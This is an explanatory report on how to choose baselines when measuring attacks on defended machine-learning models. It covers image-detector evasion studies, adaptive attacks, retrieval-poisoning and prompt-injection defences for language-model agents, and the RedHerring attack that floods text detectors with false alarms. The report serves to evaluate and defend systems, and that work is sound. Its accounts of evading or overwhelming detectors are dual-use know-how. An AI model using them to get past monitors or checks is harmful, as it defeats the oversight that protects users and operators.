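# Baselines for measuring attacks on defended models: the undefended model and the detector

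## What is compared when a defended model is attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Researchers in this field usually report a change from a starting measurement, called the baseline, such as a drop in accuracy or an increase in the number of attacks a detector misses. For a system with no defence, the only sensible baseline is the same system without the attack. Once a defence is added, there are several possible baselines, and the same experiment can show a large or small effect depending on which one the researchers choose.

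Suppose a car uses a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, to label camera pictures of road signs as "stop" or "speed limit". An attacker puts a few stickers on a stop sign. People still see a stop sign, but the classifier outputs "speed limit". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases of such errors. Suppose the manufacturer responds by adding a detector, which scores how likely it is that someone has tampered with each picture. When the score passes a threshold, the system rejects the picture and hands control to the driver.

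The undefended model is the classifier alone, and the defended model is the classifier with the detector attached. "Clean" describes only unaltered inputs.

If a researcher attacks a defended model and reports that performance fell by 35 points, the drop could be relative to how either the undefended model or the defended model performs without an attack. The undefended model can't serve as the baseline for a claim about the detector, because it has no detector.

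### Four measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, and anyone who quotes it has to specify which attempts count. If an attacker wants a car to read a sign as "speed limit" and it reads "yield" instead, the attack fails even though the car has made a mistake. ASR and accuracy under attack therefore need not add up to 100%.

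A full study measures accuracy four times, once for each combination of defence off or on and attack off or on. A(defence, attack) denotes the accuracy in each case, with 0 for off and 1 for on. The percentages below are invented, and the rest of this section uses the same imaginary car.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence off | A(0,0) = 95 | A(0,1) = 5 |
| Defence on | A(1,0) = 90 | A(1,1) = 60 |

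The distance from the best cell to the defended, attacked one is 95 − 60 = 35 points. Adding and subtracting A(1,0) splits it in two:

A(0,0) − A(1,1) = [A(0,0) − A(1,0)] + [A(1,0) − A(1,1)]

35 = 5 + 30

The defence causes the 5-point loss, which the car's owner bears whether or not anybody attacks. The 30-point loss is the effect of the attack on the system that the attacker faced. A researcher who reports 35 points as the damage done by the attack is attributing the defended model's own mistakes to the attacker. The 35 points are still meaningful as the owner's total loss compared with having no attackers and so no need for a defence, but they don't measure the effect of the attack alone.

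The defence raises accuracy under attack by A(1,1) − A(0,1) = 60 − 5 = 55 points, the difference between the two entries in the right-hand column. Whether this gain justifies losing 5 points on clean inputs depends on how often attacks occur. If a mistake is equally harmful in both situations, the gain and loss balance when one input in twelve is an attack, because 5 × 11/12 = 55 × 1/12. Below that rate, the defended car makes more mistakes overall than the undefended one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) likewise say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are very rare and errors under attack do little harm.

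The cell A(0,1) is also a check on the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to remove the defensive components and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is stopping it, and a high A(1,1) is no evidence of security.

How much a defence shrinks the attack's effect is a misleading summary of the table, because a defence can raise this number by doing more damage to clean inputs. The attack lowers the undefended car's accuracy by 90 points and the defended car's by 30, a difference of 60, which statisticians call a factorial contrast. That 60 is the sum of the 55 points the defence adds under attack and the 5 points it loses on clean inputs. A detector that left accuracy under attack at 5% and reduced clean accuracy to 5% would have a contrast of 90 despite being worthless.

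Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a real case in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a collection. An attacker can plant passages there that push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. Dahal and Xiong ran the same 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, through all four conditions and counted the answers that contained the attacker's target. With one planted passage per question, the count under attack was 60 both with a defence called TrustRAG and with no defence. On clean retrieval, TrustRAG raised the count by 12. The contrast therefore favoured TrustRAG by 12 points, even though it had prevented nothing on balance.

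TrustRAG had no net effect on how many answers named the target, because it removed the target from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. A score that counted only prevented attacks would show it blocking a third of them. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed answers and found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 introductions were. In the other 14 introductions, the model had named the target while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, the count was 35 without the defence and 11 with it. Against the same baseline, counting an attack as successful only if the answer endorsed the target changed the measured effect from no net reduction to a reduction of about two thirds.

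Researchers who test AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, use other names for the values in this table. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present, and utility under attack is the share that it solves when someone has planted instructions in the material it reads. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a defence for such agents, reports all four values. Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 82.7% of tasks and the defended one 85.1%; under attack, they completed 59.8% and 69.5%. The overall drop of 13.2 points is the sum of −2.4 from adding the defence (the defended agent did slightly better, which may well be noise) and 15.6 from the attack. The defence's benefit under attack is 9.7 points, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell by 44.3 points, from 47.0% to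 2.7%. A reader who sees only the ASR will therefore greatly overestimate how many more tasks the agent completes with the defence.

On open-ended tasks, the benefit of the defence in *Kairos* changes from positive to negative. The defence barely changed benign utility on these tasks (51.7% with it and 53.3% without), but under attack the defended agent completed 37.1% of tasks and the undefended one 55.5%, so the benefit measured in completed tasks is −18.4 points.

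A defence can also make a model much less useful when there is no attack. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, in which a detector's false alarms cut the benign utility of the language model GPT-4o from 69.0% to 41.5%. The attack success rate doesn't measure this loss of 27.5 points, yet it is what most work on defences for agents' memory reports, according to the same paper.

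### How a rejected input counts

The 90 and the 60 in the invented table depend on how the researcher scores rejected pictures. Usually, rejecting an attacked input counts as a success for the defence and rejecting a clean one counts as an error. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a strict version for a single input, in which the defence must classify the clean original correctly and must either reject or correctly classify every altered version within a permitted distance of it. Without the condition on the clean original, a system that rejected everything would count as perfectly secure.

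We can apply the rule to 100 clean road signs and 100 attacked with stickers. The classifier reads 95 of the clean signs correctly. The detector flags 5 clean signs by mistake, and if the classifier had read all 5 correctly, that leaves 90 read correctly and not flagged. Of the attacked signs, the detector flags 30 and the classifier reads another 30 correctly, so the attack fails on 60. The other 40 are misread and not flagged, so the joint success rate is 40%.

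Papers combine these outcomes in different ways. In *GAT* (2019), a clean input counts towards accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and does not reject it, while a rejected attacked input counts as properly handled regardless of its predicted class. Error is then no longer 100% minus accuracy. From the same experiment on attacked signs, researchers could report 30% correct and accepted, 40% wrong and accepted, or 60% handled properly. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives clean accuracy among accepted inputs only, alongside the rejection rate. By that measure the car scores 90 out of 95, or 94.7%, and the drop in clean accuracy from its defence shrinks from 5 points to 0.3. The other 4.7 points are now reflected in the rejection rate, so a reader who compares only accuracies will miss them.

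Under the usual rule, a rejection counts as an error on clean inputs but as a success under attack, so an attack can raise measured accuracy. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) compared an undefended image classifier with several detectors, each set to reject 10% of clean inputs. Under very weak attacks, the accuracy of every defended system rose. They explain that small alterations push images into regions far from the training data, where the detectors reject them. Part of the rise also comes from the scoring rule. The same could happen with the invented car. If its detector flags 92% of the attacks made by someone who doesn't know about it, accuracy under that attack is at least 92%, compared with 90% on clean signs. The attack then appears to improve accuracy by at least 2 points, even though the car has handed nearly every sign to the driver.

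*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns that an adversary may aim to have all inputs rejected. The usual rule would count those rejections as successes for the defence.

Credit for rejection also makes a detector's task easier than a plain classifier's, and Tramèr worked out by how much. He turns a detector that is robust on an input up to some distance into a classifier that has no option to reject and is robust up to half that distance. The classifier outputs the detector's label if the detector accepts the picture. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within half the distance for a picture that the detector accepts, and outputs that picture's label. When the attacked picture is within half the distance of the clean original, the search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original. Any picture it finds is also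 within the full distance of the original, where the detector never accepts a picture with a wrong label.

That search is too slow to be practical, but it gives a test of plausibility. A detector with 60% accuracy under attack should be as surprising as a plain classifier with 60% accuracy against alterations half as large. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Later re-evaluations broke many of these defences completely. Comparing a detector's accuracy under attack with a plain classifier's, for alterations of the same size, therefore favours the detector.

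### Why the detector needs its own baseline

Accuracy depends on both the classifier and the detector, so researchers use two other rates to measure the detector alone. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked items that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unattacked items that it flags. For the invented car, the FPR is 5%.

The undefended model has no part that raises alarms, so it has no detection rates to compare with the detector's. Crecchi and colleagues correctly report a rejection rate of zero for their undefended network, but zero is a poor baseline for a detector. If an attack cut the detector's true positive rate (TPR) from 92% to 30%, the detector would still be 30 points above that baseline, and the attack would appear to have done no harm.

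Language models complicate this slightly because a chat model with no defence attached already refuses some requests. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defences for such models, therefore measures how many more harmless prompts a model refuses with the defence than without it. The undefended model can thus be a baseline for refusals, but it still has no detection scores.

Lowering a detector's score threshold makes it flag more inputs, both attacked and unattacked. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one for any defence that rejects inputs. The most common summary of a detector is the area under this curve, the AUROC, which equals the probability that the detector scores a random attacked item above a random unattacked one. A perfect detector has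 an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

AUROC covers every threshold, including impractical ones, such as a threshold that makes a car reject half of all road signs. For this reason, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) does not use AUROC. It sets the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it classifies correctly, and chooses that threshold without looking at any attack. *FADER* allows a much looser 10%, and a TPR means little without its FPR. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* and *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) also define the clean inputs as "positive", so a 99% true positive rate in those papers corresponds to an FPR of 1% in this report.

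With the undefended model out of the running, three baselines remain for a detector.

Unattacked inputs determine the detector's threshold and false positive rate. They are also the natural baseline when an attacker tries to cause false alarms. The car's detector flags 5% of ordinary signs, so the attack accounts for any increase above 5%.

Non-adaptive attacks ignore the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a "zero-knowledge" attacker who builds altered inputs against the unprotected classifier, unaware that a detector is in place. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that resisting non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and that testing only against them is of very limited use. The non-adaptive result is still the right baseline, because it shows how well the detector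 worked before anyone tried to fool it. The car's detector catches 92% of non-adaptive attacks and 30% of adaptive ones, a loss of 62 percentage points.

Chance is the floor. A detector that flagged 5% of all pictures at random would catch 5% of the attacked ones, so at a 5% FPR the worthless score is 5%, not 0%. For AUROC the floor is 0.5. This gives a third way of stating a loss, alongside the absolute change and the change relative to the earlier score:

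share of the advantage lost = (before − after) / (before − chance)

For the TPR, the share lost is (92 − 30) / (92 − 5) = 62/87, or 71%. If the car's AUROC falls from 0.97 to 0.71 under the same adaptive attack, the share lost is (0.97 − 0.71) / (0.97 − 0.50) = 0.26/0.47, or 55%.

| Invented detector | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Absolute loss | Loss relative to earlier score | Share of advantage over chance lost |
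|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 5% FPR | 92% | 30% | 62 points | 67% | 71% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 27% | 55% |

The 27% figure is misleading because it treats an AUROC of zero as the bottom of the scale, when a detector at 0.5 is already no better than chance. Subtracting chance brings the two rows closer together, but they still differ because TPR at 5% FPR describes one threshold and AUROC describes all of them. The TPR is more relevant to an owner who cares about the threshold actually in use. It can also be expressed as missed attacks, which rise from 8 in 100 to 70 in 100, almost nine times as many.

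The share of advantage lost also has weaknesses. It can exceed 100% if the attack makes the detector rate altered pictures as more ordinary than clean ones, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. It is not very informative when the detector was poor to begin with. A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.55 to 0.50 has lost its entire advantage, though the drop would make little practical difference.

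## Ten detectors of adversarial images measured against an unprotected classifier

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label altered images correctly had failed, and several groups had turned to detecting those images instead. Carlini and Wagner took ten of these detectors from seven papers and broke all of them. Their work is still a good example of how to use an undefended model as a baseline, although it is old for the field and the networks are small.

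The experiments used two image sets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks. The undefended classifiers correctly labelled 99.4% of clean MNIST images and 91.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Three of the detectors train a neural network to tell altered images from clean ones. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the images in the collection vary along each. Two apply statistical tests. The last two blur the image or add randomness to the classifier, in the hope that an altered image will not keep its wrong label.

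### Distortion as the yardstick

An attacker who may alter a picture without limit always succeeds, since they can replace it with a different picture. The success rate is then near 100% with or without a defence, so it can't measure what the defence achieved. Carlini and Wagner instead measured how much the attacker had to change the picture. Their distortion is the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Changing four pixels by 1 each gives a distortion of 2.

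For each image, the attack searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier output a particular wrong label. The paper averages the size of this change over many images, first for the undefended classifier and then for the defended one, where the altered image must also get past the detector. The undefended classifier is a legitimate baseline here because the size of the change can be measured with or without a detector, even though a classifier without one has no detection rate.

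| Scheme | Image set | Unsecured | Secured | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues: extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues: separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Feinman and colleagues: kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Feinman and colleagues: dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Metzen and colleagues: detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
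| Feinman and colleagues: dropout | CIFAR-10 | not stated | 1.1 | about fivefold |

Kernel density estimation compares the network's internal representation of an image with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if few of them are close. The dropout method classifies an image many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if its label varies.

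Ranking the schemes by the percentages in the last column doesn't show which attacks a person would notice. The rise for Metzen's detector is about three times the rise for Grosse's, but the altered pictures still look identical to the originals. At a distance of 3.81, the MNIST digits begin to look tampered with. Dropout on CIFAR-10 has the largest increase in the table, but the alterations are still invisible at 1.1, because the undefended network fails at such a small distance that five times as much is still very little. (Carlini and Wagner give the factor of five without its baseline. Against the 0.169 from the Metzen test, it would be 6.5.) The ratio measures how much extra distortion the defence forces on the attacker, but whether that protects anyone depends on the absolute size of the distortion and the kind of picture.

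For one scheme, the distances did not matter. On CIFAR-10, its kernel density score rated the altered image as more ordinary than the original in 80% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, even though the attacker had not tried to fool it.

### Matching what the attacker knows

The distances in the table come from what Carlini and Wagner call a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. Their zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker falls between the two, knowing the detector's type and training method but not having the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks it, and hopes the altered images also fool the real system.

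The attacker's knowledge can matter far more than the defence. One of the ten schemes averages each pixel with its neighbours before classification. This looks useful against a zero-knowledge attacker, because blurring undid 80% of the ordinary attacks and the attacker had to triple the distortion for images to survive it. A perfect-knowledge attacker treats the blur as one more layer of the network and needs no extra distortion.

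For the same reason, a limited-knowledge result needs a limited-knowledge baseline. To test Grosse's scheme in this setting, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained one network on each half. They gave the attacker full access to the first network and tested the resulting images on the second. In the baseline test, with two unsecured networks, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean distortion of 5.1. Securing both networks left the success rate at 98% and raised the mean distortion by 4%, to 5.3.

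Now suppose that a researcher skips the baseline run and compares 5.3 with the only unsecured figure to hand, the white-box 2.05. ("White-box" means that the attacker can see the parameters, "black-box" that they are hidden.) The defence then appears to make attacks 2.6 times as hard. That factor splits in two:

5.3 / 2.05 = (5.1 / 2.05) × (5.3 / 5.1)

2.59 = 2.49 × 1.04

The 2.49 comes from withholding the network and training on half the data, which would hinder the attacker just as much if there were no defence. Only the 1.04 is due to Grosse's scheme. Comparing a secured white-box network at 2.26 with an unsecured black-box one at 5.1, the opposite mismatch, would make the defence appear to more than halve the distortion an attacker needs.

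When a detector is separate from the classifier, Carlini and Wagner also let the limited-knowledge attacker see the classifier and withhold only the detector, because they want to measure the detector. If they hid both, part of any gain would come from hiding the classifier.

Giving the attacker equal knowledge in both tests is still not quite enough for a fair comparison, as the dropout scheme shows. Its white-box attack needed a distortion of 3.68 on MNIST, and the same method worked on an unseen copy of the network 98% of the time at 4.23. That is below the 5.1 needed against the *unsecured* network in the Grosse test. A difference in the quality of the two attacks is a more likely explanation than dropout making a black-box attack easier. The attack built for dropout has to work on many random versions of a network at once, which should help it work on an unseen network too. If so, 5.1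 overstates the distortion a competent black-box attacker needs against an undefended network, and a fair baseline would use the better attack there too.

### A weak network as the baseline

Bhagoji and colleagues proposed using PCA to reduce each image to a few components before classifying it, so that an attacker can manipulate only those. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the network, each on between 9 and 784 components. The version with 25 was the hardest to attack, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the version with all 784.

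The defence triples the robustness of its own network, but that network is easy to fool. Shrinking the image discards the layout of the pixels, so Bhagoji's scheme cannot use a convolutional network, the standard design for images, and uses a plainer, fully connected one instead. Almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network was harder to attack than the best of the 26, and more accurate on clean digits.

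To separate the effect of the defence from that of the network design, Carlini and Wagner tried a variant that shrinks the image, restores it to full size and passes it to a convolutional network. This was no more robust than the same kind of network without the shrinking step. The factor of three correctly shows that shrinking the input helps the network it was measured on, but the defended system does not beat the best unprotected classifier available, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a system.

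### Detection rates and the 1% rule

Distortion describes the whole system. For the detector alone, Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), or at least the TPR at a 1% FPR. Accuracy alone is not enough, because very different detectors can have the same accuracy. On an equal mix of clean and altered images, a detector that catches a fifth of the altered ones and never raises a false alarm is 60% accurate, and it could be useful. A detector that catches every altered image but flags 80% of the clean ones is also 60% accurate, though few people could tolerate that many false alarms.

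Metzen's detector shows why a TPR should be read alongside its FPR. The detector caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, also made without knowledge of the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner managed to train had a TPR of 81% at an FPR of 28%. The 18-point drop in TPR understates the loss, because flagging images at random at that FPR would also catch 28% of the altered ones, which leaves an advantage over chance of 53 points. False alarms would also far outnumber correct detections if few images were altered. Out of 10,000 images of which 100 are altered, this detector would flag 81 altered images and 2,772 clean ones. With the same TPR at a 1% FPR, it would flag 99 clean ones.

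The first stage of a PCA scheme by Li and Li showed the same 18-point drop in TPR, but its FPR also rose, so its overall loss was much larger. It had a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 0% in its original evaluation, and 62% at 37% against the stronger attack on MNIST, so its advantage over chance fell from 80 points to 25. Some of that loss may come from the change of image set, as the original evaluation used ImageNet. The scheme chains several stages and rejects an image if any stage flags it, so false positives accumulate, and the full chain rejected 92% of clean digits.

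### A strong defence or a weak attack

All of these comparisons depend on how well the attack searches. The measured distortion is only the smallest that the search found, so a poor search makes the defence look stronger than it is.

On MNIST, the dropout detector caught 75% of images from the zero-knowledge attack. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into one function and attacked that, as they had with earlier schemes, and the detector still caught 60%. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that an adaptive attack lowers detection by about 15 points, and dropout would have looked fairly robust. They then found that their function was poorly scaled, which gave the search little guidance. A second version, which tried to fool many random copies of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time, so detection fell by at least 73 points from the original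 75%.

The attackers kept looking because they had set out to break the scheme. A defence's own designers have less reason to be suspicious when an attack fails. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes planting a weakness in the defended model and checking whether the attack finds it, a test that doesn't rely on anyone's persistence.

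Zimmermann and colleagues' binarization test works on one clean image at a time. The researcher keeps all of the defended network except its last layer and draws two groups of random variants of the image, one well inside the permitted distance and one exactly at the limit. The researcher then trains a new last layer to put the two groups in different classes. If it separates them perfectly, the attacker may use any variant at the limit and the new classifier labels each one differently from the clean image, so at least one successful attack exists. The researcher runs the original attack on this altered model, repeats the procedure for many images and records how often the attack succeeds. The test's pass mark is 95%.

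This score also needs a baseline, because some planted weaknesses are easy to find by chance. The baseline is a random attack that tries about as many random variants as the real attack makes queries to the model. If the real attack does little better, a high score isn't evidence that it is strong. For one defence, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time at every setting tried, so even a perfect score would have been less than 25 points higher.

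An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, it must find planted images that the detector lets through. But a detector built for the original task may rarely reject anything in the new one, in which case an attack that ignores the detector would pass. The inverted version therefore plants images that the detector flags, and the attack must find those.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. One of the eleven was for a detector whose designers had reported 99% accuracy under attack. Their attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and cut the accuracy to below 12%. For another defence, the original attack found the planted weakness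 4% of the time. The evaluation code had a bug, and fixing it and searching for longer cut the defence's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation, since two faulty evaluations passed it. One was the evaluation where random guessing did so well. In the other, the attack worked but the researchers had aimed it at the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted, which suggests that better attacks exist. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but it does not show how robust the defence is.

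### Later comparisons with undefended models

The same problem appears, measured in accuracy, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. For most of the thirteen, the new evaluation fixes the size of the alteration and counts how many images the model still labels correctly.

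One of these defences, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's answers. The same network without the blending kept 42.5% accuracy under attack. (It was not an ordinary network, since its makers had trained it on attacked images.) The benefit of the blending shrinks as the attack on it improves:

| Attack on the defended model | Accuracy under attack | Benefit over 42.5% |
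|---|---|---|
| Attack that ignores the defence | 63.4% | 20.9 points |
| Original adaptive attack | about 57% | about 14.5 points |
| New adaptive attack | 43.9% | 1.4 points |

Nobody touched the baseline or the defence between these rows.

In two other cases, Tramèr and colleagues measured distortion, as in 2017. Fooling an image classifier that had a filtering step required changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model. A detector for tampered speech recordings raised the required distortion by 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

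Sometimes adding a defence made the results worse. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All replaces a standard component of the network with a deliberately discontinuous one, which disrupts attacks that follow the slope of the network's output. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy when they combined it with training on attacked images. The new attack reduced this to 0.16%, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network would have been more robust with the training alone. The designers of a detector called The Odds are Odd claimed a 71.4% detection rate. Against the final attack, it detected none of the attacked images but still flagged some clean ones, which is worse than chance.

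That detector does much better in *Beware the Black-Box*, a study of black-box attacks. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They subtracted the undefended network's accuracy under attack from the defended one's, which is A(1,1) − A(0,1) in the earlier notation. Their strongest attacker had all the training data and could query the defended model to label that data, but couldn't see the model's parameters.

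Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on each image set. On CIFAR-10 the exceptions were The Odds are Odd, which gained 31.9 points against one attack, and Buffer Zones, which gained 66.7. This is consistent with the detection rate of zero, because that attacker could see everything. A comparison with no defence means little unless the attacker is specified. The gain also depends on the image set. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, The Odds are Odd gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST.

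The 25-point line is at best a rough guide, since the possible gain depends on how badly the undefended network does, as Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge. Two of their results for the largest version of Buffer Zones show how misleading the line can be. Both are for CIFAR-10 and a simpler attacker who never queries the defence. The last column applies the earlier break-even calculation, using the 17.1 points of clean accuracy that this defence loses.

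| Attack | Undefended | Defended | Gain | Share of the attack's successes removed | Share of inputs that must be attacks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 38.4% | 89.2% | 50.8 points | 82% | 25% |
| C&W | 92.3% | 99.8% | 7.5 points | 97% | 70% |

Buffer Zones gains far more points against MIM than against C&W. It removes a larger share of C&W's successes, but C&W had few to begin with. Points are the better guide for the owner here, because the defence is almost perfect against C&W and still not worth having unless about 70% of all inputs are attacks.

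The undefended baseline must also be the same network as the defended one in every respect except the defence. Mahmood and colleagues found that k-Winners-Take-All often did slightly worse under attack than no defence on CIFAR-10. They had built the defended and undefended networks in different software libraries, which made the defended one 5.3 points less accurate on clean images. They attribute the worse results under attack to this difference, so those results are weak evidence that the defence itself does harm.

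It is hard to say whether researchers now routinely report results for the undefended model under a matched attack. The two 2026 papers on AI agents discussed earlier, *Kairos* and *The Price of Safety*, suggest opposite answers. Neither deals with image detectors, and two papers are too few to establish what is usual.

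## An attack that makes text detectors raise false alarms

The attackers in the previous section wanted altered inputs to pass as ordinary ones. An attacker can instead make a detector raise so many false alarms that people stop relying on it. Rusert (2025) built such an attack for text in *RedHerring Attack*. Measuring it requires two baselines, one for the classifier and one for the detector.

Rusert imagines a website that screens its posts. A classifier labels each post, for example as hate speech or not, and a detector checks whether someone has reworded the post to mislead the classifier. If the detector flags a post, a human moderator reads it and sees both results. The RedHerring attack is designed to alter a text so that the detector flags it, the classifier still labels it correctly and the meaning stays the same for a reader. Rusert argues that moderators who keep finding that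 flagged posts were labelled correctly will come to distrust the detector, and the company may abandon it.

The study uses four datasets. AG News contains news items on four topics, while IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 contain film reviews labelled positive or negative. The classifiers are small language models published by 2020, such as ALBERT and RoBERTa.

All three detectors disturb the text and check how the classifier's output changes. WDR, from *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), removes one word at a time. In attacked text, removing a planted word often restores the original label, and a second model learns to recognise this pattern. FGWS, from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), swaps rare words for common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's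 confidence in its label drops too far. UAPAD, from *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023), adds a fixed disturbance to the numbers that represent the text and flags the text if the label changes.

RedHerring finds the word that most influences the classifier, then tries inserting different words beside it until the detector raises an alarm and the classifier is still right. In one Rotten Tomatoes review, inserting "more" before "fresh" set off the WDR detector.

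### One result with two baselines

With ALBERT as the classifier and FGWS as the detector, Rusert's results on AG News are:

| | Unaltered texts | RedHerring texts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 94.2% | 97.6% | +3.4 |
| Detector accuracy | 81.9% | 31.5% | −50.4 |
| Texts flagged | 18.1% | 68.5% | +50.4 |

Rusert counts every flag in this test as a mistake, so the detector's accuracy is simply the share of texts that it leaves unflagged.

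The classifier's baseline is its accuracy on unaltered text, which is the same with or without the detector because the detector only passes posts to a moderator and never changes a label. The detector's baseline has to be its own behaviour on the same texts, because the classifier alone raises no alarms. Both comparisons are needed. If the classifier's accuracy had also collapsed, many of the extra alarms would have been justified. Someone who looked only at the classifier would conclude that the attack had helped the website.

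Using the baseline from the paper that introduced the detector would also give a wrong answer. Mozes and colleagues set the FGWS threshold so that the detector flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts, but they did not use AG News or ALBERT. With a 10% baseline, the attack would appear to add 58.5 percentage points of false alarms instead of 50.4.

Rusert also prints a table of "false positive rates", but the entry for this case, 50.4, is the increase over the baseline. The false positive rate (FPR) under attack is 68.5%. The increase is the right measure of the attack's effect, but a company working out how many moderators it needs should use 68.5%. For WDR with RoBERTa on IMDB, the table gives 12.1, although the detector flagged 24.6% of the attacked texts.

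The average drops in detector accuracy vary slightly within the paper:

| Where Rusert gives the average | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 39 | 61 | 36 |
| Main results | 38.7 | 62.3 | 39.0 |
| Conclusion | 39 | 60 | 37 |

The abstract gives only a range of 20 to 71 points, which matches the averages for single datasets. Individual drops in the main results run from 12.1 to 77.4. For FGWS with ALBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, the main results show a drop of 69.9 points, but the table of "false positive rates" shows 55.5. Using 55.5 in the average gives 61, the figure in the introduction, which probably explains at least one of the discrepancies. These discrepancies don't change the overall finding, but it is safer to work from the individual results.

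Averages of this kind also don't show how far each detector's score could fall. With DistilBERT on SST-2, FGWS left only 48.7% of unaltered texts unflagged, and the attack reduced that to 3.0%. This drop of 45.7 points is smaller than the 50.4-point drop on AG News, even though the detector ended up flagging nearly every text on SST-2.

### The mix of texts in the test set

Before trying RedHerring, Rusert checked that the detectors worked. The AG News test set for this check had 1,000 unaltered texts and 1,000 altered by PWWS, an ordinary attack that replaces words with synonyms to make the classifier fail. The detector FGWS scored 89.8% on this mixture with ALBERT. It would be careless to say that RedHerring cut that accuracy to 31.5%, a fall of 58.3 points.

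The extra 7.9 points have nothing to do with RedHerring. If *p* is the share of attacked texts in a test set, then

accuracy = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates. Taking the 18.1% FPR from the unaltered texts, a score of 89.8% on an even mixture implies a TPR of 97.7%. FGWS is better at catching PWWS than at leaving ordinary texts alone, so adding PWWS texts raises its score. The same detector can therefore have very different starting scores:

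| Share of PWWS texts | Detector accuracy | Apparent fall to 31.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.9% | 50.4 points |
| 10% | 83.5% | 52.0 points |
| 50% | 89.8% | 58.3 points |
| 100% | 97.7% | 66.2 points |

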